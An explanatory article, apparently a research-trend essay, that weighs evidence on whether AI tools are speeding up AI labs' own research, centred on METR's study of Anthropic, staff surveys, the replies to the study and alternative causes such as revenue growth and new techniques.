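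OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organization how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40%. If a team of 60 with agents produces as much as a team of 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive (100/60). That assumes output is proportional to the number of people. If adding people brings diminishing returns, the implied gain is smaller. The estimate also relies on answers to a hypothetical question.

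METR has long been skeptical of such answers. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary of a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on a random selection of them. The programmers believed that the tools had cut their time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason not to rely on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

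### METR's study of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of a laboratory's research pace came out on November 5. From August 12 to October 29, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according to passages quoted by Mowshowitz.

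The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae (2026), an earlier Anthropic estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If progress is twice as fast as before, 80% of the increase would bring it to 1.8 times the old pace. The same calculation gives 1.24 times at the low end of METR's range and 2.6 times at the high end.

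Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work in informal polls. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company.

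Under the bottleneck formula, the two figures could both be right. If AI makes 55% of the necessary work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole company works twice as fast. Making 67% of the work four times as fast would have the same result, so we can't confirm the staff's estimates from the company's overall pace.

METR also lists reasons its estimate could be wrong. The index consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace seem faster by comparison. If the normal pace were 20% faster than the one METR used, the factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

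METR found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further acceleration in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. The slow parts at OpenAI are consistent with the finding, since a bottleneck can keep progress growing far more slowly than agent hours without ending the acceleration.

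### Replies to the study

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. In a response reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

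Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and tokens. They also mention disagreements within METR's team. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and might have welcomed evidence of rapid progress. But its chief executive had just called for a slower pace, and METR said the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

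Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising but notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The study is more credible because METR's team did not expect its conclusion, though outsiders still have to take much of it on trust.

### Money and other inputs

Progress could also have accelerated because the companies had more money to spend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which helps produce better models. A laboratory with three times as many GPUs for experiments could test many more ideas even if its researchers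 had no AI help.

METR partly answers this objection in its study. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. That power was still growing, but steady growth explains only a steady pace of improvement. Computing power for experiments and the number and skill of the staff are separate factors. METR had data on these too, but because of the redactions, outsiders cannot see how it accounted for them.

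New techniques are another possible cause. In April, Epoch AI attributed the acceleration it found in AI capabilities to reasoning models. METR likewise believes that causes other than AI assistance played a large role at Anthropic in late 2025. An important invention can speed up progress for a year or more, regardless of how many hours the agents work.

### Working longer, working faster or working in parallel

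Even if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, it need not have done so by working without rest. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. An assistant that writes a program in ten minutes instead of a day saves its user most of that day, even if it never runs overnight.

When work divides into separate parts, a laboratory can get the same 24 agent-hours by running one agent for 24 hours or three agents for eight. Adding copies can therefore substitute for endurance, and a laboratory can add far more copies than it can add hours overnight. Endurance matters more when each step depends on the last, as in the example with six-hour experiments. Small errors also accumulate over long chains of dependent steps, and agents may follow a bad decision for days.

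To measure the value of constant work, a laboratory could randomly assign similar projects to two schedules, keeping the model, total agent-hours and computing power the same. Some projects would have one agent running around the clock, and others three agents that stop when the researchers go home. If the single-agent projects got further, working without a break would be valuable in itself. If they fell behind, the most likely reasons would be that nobody was there at night to correct the agent, or that three attempts at a problem are better than one long one.
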